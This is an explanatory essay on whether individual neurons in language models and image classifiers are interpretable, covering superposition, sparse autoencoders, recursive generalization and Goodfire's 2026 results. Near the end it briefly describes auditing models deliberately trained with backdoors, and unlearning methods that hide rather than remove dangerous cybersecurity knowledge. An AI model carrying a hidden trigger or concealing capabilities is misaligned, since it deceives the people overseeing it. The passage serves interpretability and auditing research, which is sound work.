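Suppose a layer has two neurons, A and B, but has to represent three features: whether a text is in French, whether it contains a DNA sequence, and whether it is about baseball. Neuron A fires on French, neuron B fires on DNA, and both fire on baseball. Three neurons in a later layer can recover the features from the activations of A and B.

| Text | a | b | French: ReLU(a − b) | DNA: ReLU(b − a) | Baseball: ReLU(a + b − 1) |
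|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DNA | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Baseball | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| French and DNA | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A later neuron receives a − b, the activation of A minus that of B, if its input vector has a dot product of 1 with A's output vector and −1 with B's, so ordinary neurons can do all of this. Although A and B are both polysemantic, the later neurons correctly identify the feature when a text has only one. But a French text with a DNA sequence produces the same activations as a text about baseball, so the model misclassifies it as a baseball text.

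Interference matters less when features rarely occur together. If each feature appears independently in 1% of texts, only about 1% of the texts with any of the features have more than one. If each appears in 30% of texts, the figure is 33%. Superposition therefore works best for rare features. A real layer has thousands of neurons, which leaves room for many more nearly perpendicular directions, so any two features interfere much less than in this example.

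The arrangement is arbitrary, which makes individual neurons hard to interpret. Baseball has nothing to do with French, and the network could just as well have used both neurons for DNA and one for baseball. A researcher who knew everything that neuron A fires on would still know little about what the model uses it for. They would first have to work out the three features.

A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two gated neurons, whose activations can be negative, might represent only two features. If French gives the activations (1, 1) and DNA gives (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features. But there are as many neurons as features, and the two directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists this case along with two others: features that the network represents nonlinearly, and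 compositional representations that don't consist of features.

### Why researchers turned to sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the cause, there are two obvious responses. One is to change the model so that features line up with neurons, as Anthropic tried to do with SoLU. The other is to leave the model alone and train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to recover the features. In its basic form, it takes a layer's activations a and computes

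f = ReLU(aW_enc + b)

â = fW_dec

Here f has one number per feature, and there are usually several times as many features as neurons. Each row of W_dec is the direction of one feature, with length 1. Training minimises

|a − â|² + λ × (sum of f)

where the squared error rewards an accurate copy of the activations, the sum penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them.

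In the toy layer, the autoencoder can reconstruct the activations (1, 1) in two ways. It can combine the French and DNA directions, each with a value of 1, for a sum of 2. Or it can use the baseball direction alone, (0.71, 0.71), with a value of 1.41. The penalty favours baseball because its total is smaller, and baseball is usually the correct interpretation because French and DNA rarely occur together.

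*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) compared the neurons of a one-layer transformer with features learned from their activations. A human rater scored both for interpretability on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what it represented, and the median feature scored 12. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, explains the motivation for the work: researchers understand exactly the simple arithmetic each neuron does, but not why that arithmetic produces the behaviour they see.

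The result was influential, and autoencoders became the standard tool for several years. But a one-layer model is an odd choice for judging neurons, because it has no earlier feedforward layers to process their inputs and no later layers to use their outputs. Neurons in a deep model could be easier or harder to understand.

### What autoencoders cost

An autoencoder never copies the activations exactly. Bushnaq (2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*) measured the error in terms of training compute. Replacing the residual stream at one layer with the copy from one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made the model predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Studying a circuit of features requires autoencoders at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse.

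Papers on autoencoders made the damage look smaller because they reported it on a linear scale. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, since reducing loss takes more compute when it is already low. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind agreed but said the right scaling curve for a given model is hard to find, and guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway. These estimates are from 2024, and newer autoencoders may do better.

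Another drawback is that larger dictionaries keep dividing features into finer ones, so the researcher's choice of dictionary size partly determines what counts as a single feature. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, an autoencoder with 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. An autoencoder with 4,096 features had three, for different kinds of base64 text.

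These drawbacks would be acceptable if neurons were unusable, but they are harder to justify if neurons work about as well. Arora and colleagues had already found that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of autoencoder features.

### Recursive generalization

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that the case for superposition was mostly a mistake. He revisits the early examples that persuaded the field, some of which came from his own work at OpenAI. Cammarata, who is now at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, calls the essay a working hypothesis.

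His rival explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gains new triggers one at a time during training, each close to one it already has. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to the word "diy", and later to the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might find "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated and call the neuron polysemantic, even though "diy" links them.

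The two explanations differ on which features can share a neuron. Under superposition, almost any features can share one as long as they rarely interfere. Under recursive generalization, a neuron's triggers should form a chain of neighbours and appear in that order during training.

Cammarata's main evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier used in much of the early work on circuits. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. When he retrained it with newer architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of them were. He attributes the original difficulty to architectural problems that overloaded the later layers, and to weak tools that made those layers look less interpretable than they were.

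He also trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, where a large version had separate neurons for many kinds of car. If networks pack unrelated things into the same neuron when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should have done this the most, but they did not.

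This is good evidence against superposition in InceptionV1, because it varies the shortage of neurons that is supposed to cause it. It is weaker evidence about language models, because an image classifier has far less to represent than a model trained on a large part of the internet. Even a small classifier may never be as short of neurons.

The essay also reinterprets the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They assumed that later neurons recovered the car from that combination, as the later neurons in the toy example recover baseball. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network uses the combination. He knows of no other published circuit that appears to spread a feature across unrelated neurons and then recover it.

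The closest candidate for superposition in language models may be the three "social security" neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in Pythia. The sum of their activations picks out the phrase, but no single neuron does. Superposition also requires a later neuron that uses this sum, and the experiment showed only that a researcher could use it.

*Computation in superposition*, which holds that networks store more facts than they have components, also says that there are few concrete examples of a network computing with knowledge stored this way. The paper presents a small network, built by hand to recognise valid pairs of first and last names, for comparison with a trained one.

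A weakness of recursive generalization is that people are good at finding connections. Bolukbasi and colleagues' raters found patterns in random directions in BERT as easily as in its coordinates. Given a list of unrelated triggers, a motivated reader can probably think of a chain that joins them. Following a neuron through training is a much better test, because the links of the chain have to appear in the right order. Cammarata reports that the explanation holds everywhere he has looked, including in the least legible neurons he could find in the original InceptionV1 design. But he chose the neurons himself, so it would help to repeat the test on a random sample, with raters who don't know which explanation they are testing.

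### A rough audit of Qwen3-32B

A "neuron pole" is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a gated neuron has two. In the essay, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

The 90% figure is a share of poles, not neurons. If a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and the two jobs could differ. For example, Choi and colleagues' neuron that is positive on "east coast" and negative on places around Seattle would have one main job at each pole. Whether it has a single role depends on whether "American regions" counts as one role.

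Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and says the number depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for Donald Trump also fires weakly on MAGA hats and people connected with him, and a neuron for the *Titanic* fires weakly on other voyages and steam engines. A lower threshold counts more roles like these, which he considers related. When he examined small samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures.

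Whether a neuron appears to have a single role also depends on the tool used to study it. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's "unrelated jobs" turned out to be cases where the next word was "boat", which the tool didn't show because it used only the preceding text. The "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap describe, which fires for a password cracker and for a Gospel, looks polysemantic for the same reason.

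For contrast, Cammarata cites the score of 0 from *Towards Monosemanticity* and a result from OpenAI's 2023 project on automatic descriptions. That project, which he started, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The jump from 1.7% to 90% does not measure progress, because the models, the tools and the criteria all changed. OpenAI required a high score on predicting activations, which is much stricter than judging that a pole has one main job.

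Outside researchers were divided. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, gives several of their replies. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Nanda found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability. Cammarata said that some readers had taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter remains an open question.

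"Little more than a hunch" is a harsh description of the InceptionV1 experiments but a fair one of the 90% figure. These replies date from October, before Goodfire published its technical results on language models.

### How many activations a model can do without

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, reported those results on 10 November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. In each layer, the experts that the router chooses for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. When the researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

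Tigges and colleagues conclude that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is extreme, above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. The model survived an intervention that should have ruined it if weak activations were as important as strong ones. If this conclusion is right, a description of what a neuron does would need to cover only about 6% of its activations.

Bushnaq's argument about autoencoders also suggests that a 2.9% rise in loss isn't trivial. Suppose, for illustration, that the model's loss is 2.0, of which 1.7 is unavoidable and the other 0.3 shrinks in proportion to compute to the power of −0.15. A 2.9% rise adds 0.058, and training a model to that higher loss would take only about 31% of the original compute. The damage is still much less than Bushnaq's estimate for a single autoencoder at a single layer, even though the ablation applies to every layer at once.

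Loss on ordinary text can also hide damage to particular abilities. Tigges and colleagues restored the model's reasoning by bringing back double-negative activations. These are usually weak, so a rule that keeps only the strongest activations will tend to discard them. The finding fits with the damage to grammar that Kong and colleagues caused by removing negative gate readings from a few neurons, but it fits less well with the paper's general claim that a model depends more on stronger activations. If reasoning relies on weak activations, descriptions of the strong ones leave out something important.

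The numbers above all come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, 17 of them dense and six of them mixtures of experts. For each model, the study found how many neurons had to be kept on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
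|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell as models got larger in all four families. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold. Even the lowest of these shares is well above the 7.8% that Goodfire reported.

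Part of that gap comes from how Goodfire counted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rose to about 18%. A shared expert with 512 neurons would give this figure, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) is 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced the share needed to stay within the same loss to 12%.

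The rising counts are compatible with each neuron having one role, since a model could need 286,000 neurons for a token and still use each of them for one thing. But they do show that larger models don't become simpler to explain token by token. Some of the increase may come from the test itself. Larger models have lower losses, so 2.9% of the loss is a smaller amount for them and a stricter limit.

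### The router's part

If a router sends mostly computer code to one expert, all of that expert's neurons will seem to specialise in code, even if none of them would respond differently to code than to poetry.

inneratom-ai found that expert neurons do look unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but only on the tokens the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, the study replaced the router's groups with groups made by k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts vectors into clusters by similarity. The neurons then looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those two models therefore comes from sorting the tokens, which a simple algorithm can do about as well as the router.

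A neuron's role in this model is narrow because it only processes tokens that the router sends to its expert. The finding makes it risky to assume that neurons in dense models are equally selective, although Cammarata's impression from his audits is that the two kinds of model are roughly similar. inneratom-ai has not yet repeated the check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the result could differ because the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

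### Grouping a neuron's firings by circuit

Most earlier work decided whether a neuron had one role by comparing the texts that activate it. Tigges and colleagues treat the texts as secondary. A model can use a neuron for the same purpose in passages that look unrelated, and can perform different computations on passages that look similar.

One method traces which earlier neurons drove a given firing and which later neurons used its output. The result is called a subcircuit. The method then clusters a neuron's subcircuits, so that firings with similar causes and effects fall into the same group, or "mode". A neuron that fires for both a password cracker and a Gospel could have one mode if later neurons use its output in the same way, or two if the causes differ enough.

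Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal importance. The rest had only a few important modes. According to the paper, some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. One example is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado", which may or may not be the reason.

Grouping by circuit improves on reading lists of examples because it is based on what the model does with a neuron, not on whether a person can see a connection between two texts. But counting roles is still a problem, because a clustering algorithm can split one role into several or merge several into one depending on its settings, as happened with the number of meanings per neuron in NeuronScope. Finding "overwhelmingly" one mode also doesn't rule out rare modes, which could matter a great deal to someone looking for rare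 behaviour.

Tigges and colleagues also ran baselines with random directions in place of neurons, to check that their methods don't find order everywhere. Without this comparison, it would be hard to rule out the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT. Tigges and colleagues conclude that neurons are atomic units of computation, which is a stronger claim than calling them convenient units.

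They also follow two circuits to see how the model handles neurons with mixed meanings. Presumably other neurons active at the same time help determine which meaning applies. In the toy layer, when neuron A fires, neuron B's activation shows whether the text is French or about baseball. If real models do the same, the difference between "a few polysemantic neurons" and superposition is one of degree. The useful question is then how often a later neuron must combine several earlier ones to distinguish the meanings of one of them.

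### Descriptions that predict firing

The third claim in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* is that short descriptions can predict a neuron's behaviour. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description, and a separate judge model then had to use it. Tigges and colleagues report three results:

- The judge could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.
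- Activations simulated from the description recovered 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron.
- Text written from the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Distinguishing passages that make a neuron fire from random text is the easiest of these tests. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. Among 1,000 ordinary passages, the judge would flag the one that makes the neuron fire and about 50 that don't, so only about 2% of the flagged passages would be correct. Random text also contains few near misses, so it would rarely expose an overly broad description, such as the "days of the week" one that Huang and colleagues tested.

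The 73% is more impressive, because it depends on what the neuron does for the model. The researchers ablate the neuron, which raises the loss, then substitute the activations that the judge predicts at each token and measure how much of the increase disappears. The percentage covers only strong activations, and it is a share of the increase that a perfect simulation could reverse. If ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and a perfect simulation could reverse 0.008 of that, a score of 73% would mean reversing 0.0058, or 58% of the whole increase.

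It is hard to write text that sets a new record for a neuron using only a vague description, so this result shows that the descriptions contain something specific, though they may be incomplete. Someone who knew only about the Colorado mode could set a record with a passage full of Colorado place names without knowing that the neuron also responds to tornadoes.

Together, the tests are much stronger than a correlation on a neuron's top examples, the measure researchers used to score most earlier descriptions. A fair next test would use inputs that nearly fit each description, chosen to try to prove it wrong.

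### Which texts the results cover

A neuron's apparent role can depend on the corpus, as with coordinate 221 of BERT. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises this concern about both Goodfire publications. One of the original reasons to study a model's mechanisms was to anticipate behaviour that nobody had seen, including harmful behaviour in new situations, where descriptions that work on familiar text may be least reliable.

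The post suggests several kinds of text to try:

- patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt, such as observations from a randomly generated environment
- random words strung together
- "glitch" tokens that make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other texts that developers emphasise in training
- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training

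It also proposes that an explanation of what the model will do should be more informative than reading the prompt. Few results on neurons or autoencoder features meet that standard so far.

Goodfire's record-setting texts partly answer the objection, since they activate neurons more strongly than anything in the corpus does. But a model wrote them to fit the descriptions, so they test the kinds of triggers researchers already know about. A jailbreak might activate the same neuron for a reason that no description mentions. If anything, recursive generalization makes this more likely, because some triggers in a neuron's chain may be too rare to appear in ordinary text.

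### Superposition in the residual stream

Even if every neuron had one role, superposition could make a model hard to interpret. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons that write to a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, so their output vectors can't all be perpendicular.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained model that is short of capacity, but not in its feedforward neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, that compression is needed much more in the stream, and that the work of correcting the resulting errors would probably outweigh the gain. She also cites results from VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into components. A feedforward layer that used superposition to compute more functions than it has neurons should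 have more active components than neurons, but VPD found fewer.

The first three reasons are judgements about trade-offs, and training might lead to a different balance. The count from VPD is more direct evidence, but VPD can miss components, and those it misses would probably be the rare ones, which are best suited to superposition.

In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic still started from the older view that neurons are polysemantic and that each activation contributes to several features, depending on context. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study what they call interference weights, which are large connecting weights that do nothing useful or even do harm. These weights arise between some pairs of components when many components communicate through a narrow stream, and the problem would remain even with perfect features.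 In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections linked features that were never active together across millions of tokens.

A large dot product between one neuron's output vector and a later neuron's input vector suggests that the earlier neuron drives the later one, but if the two never fire on the same text, the connection should be irrelevant. Goodfire's subcircuits avoid much of this problem because they are based on particular firings as well as the weights. However, each subcircuit describes the model only on the texts that produced it.

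### From roles to behaviour

Jacob Hilton, of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' internals that anyone understands at under 0.01% and wrote that Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. It is unclear how to measure such a percentage, but Hilton and Cammarata could both be right. Someone could know the main job of every neuron and still be unable to explain why a model wrote a particular proof or deceived a user, just as knowing what every function in a large program does would not explain a bug that involves a hundred of them.

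The effects of changing a model's activations may not scale or add up simply. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that produces four different behaviours when added to a model's activations at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer the model towards one task, but whose sum steers it towards an unrelated one.

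Hewitt's result shows that a neuron's effect need not have a single meaning, even though its output vector never changes direction, apart from its sign. A neuron might do one thing with an activation of 1 and another with an activation of 10, and two neurons might have a combined effect that isn't apparent from either one's description. However, Hewitt found these vectors by searching for them, and training may rarely produce neurons like this. In Goodfire's data, strong activations usually fall into one mode, which suggests that it doesn't happen often, at least within the range of activations that occur on ordinary text.

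Neurons have nevertheless proved useful for studying some complicated behaviour. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. Researchers had deliberately trained the models to misbehave, for example by inserting a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. The comparison helped an auditor find what the training had added, and it suggested that fine-tuning mostly reuses functions that neurons already had.

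They also examined models that developers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the changes in individual neurons helped to show how. Both studies had a second copy of the model without the behaviour in question, which someone studying an ordinary model lacks. A researcher who can compare the two copies needs to explain only the neurons that changed.
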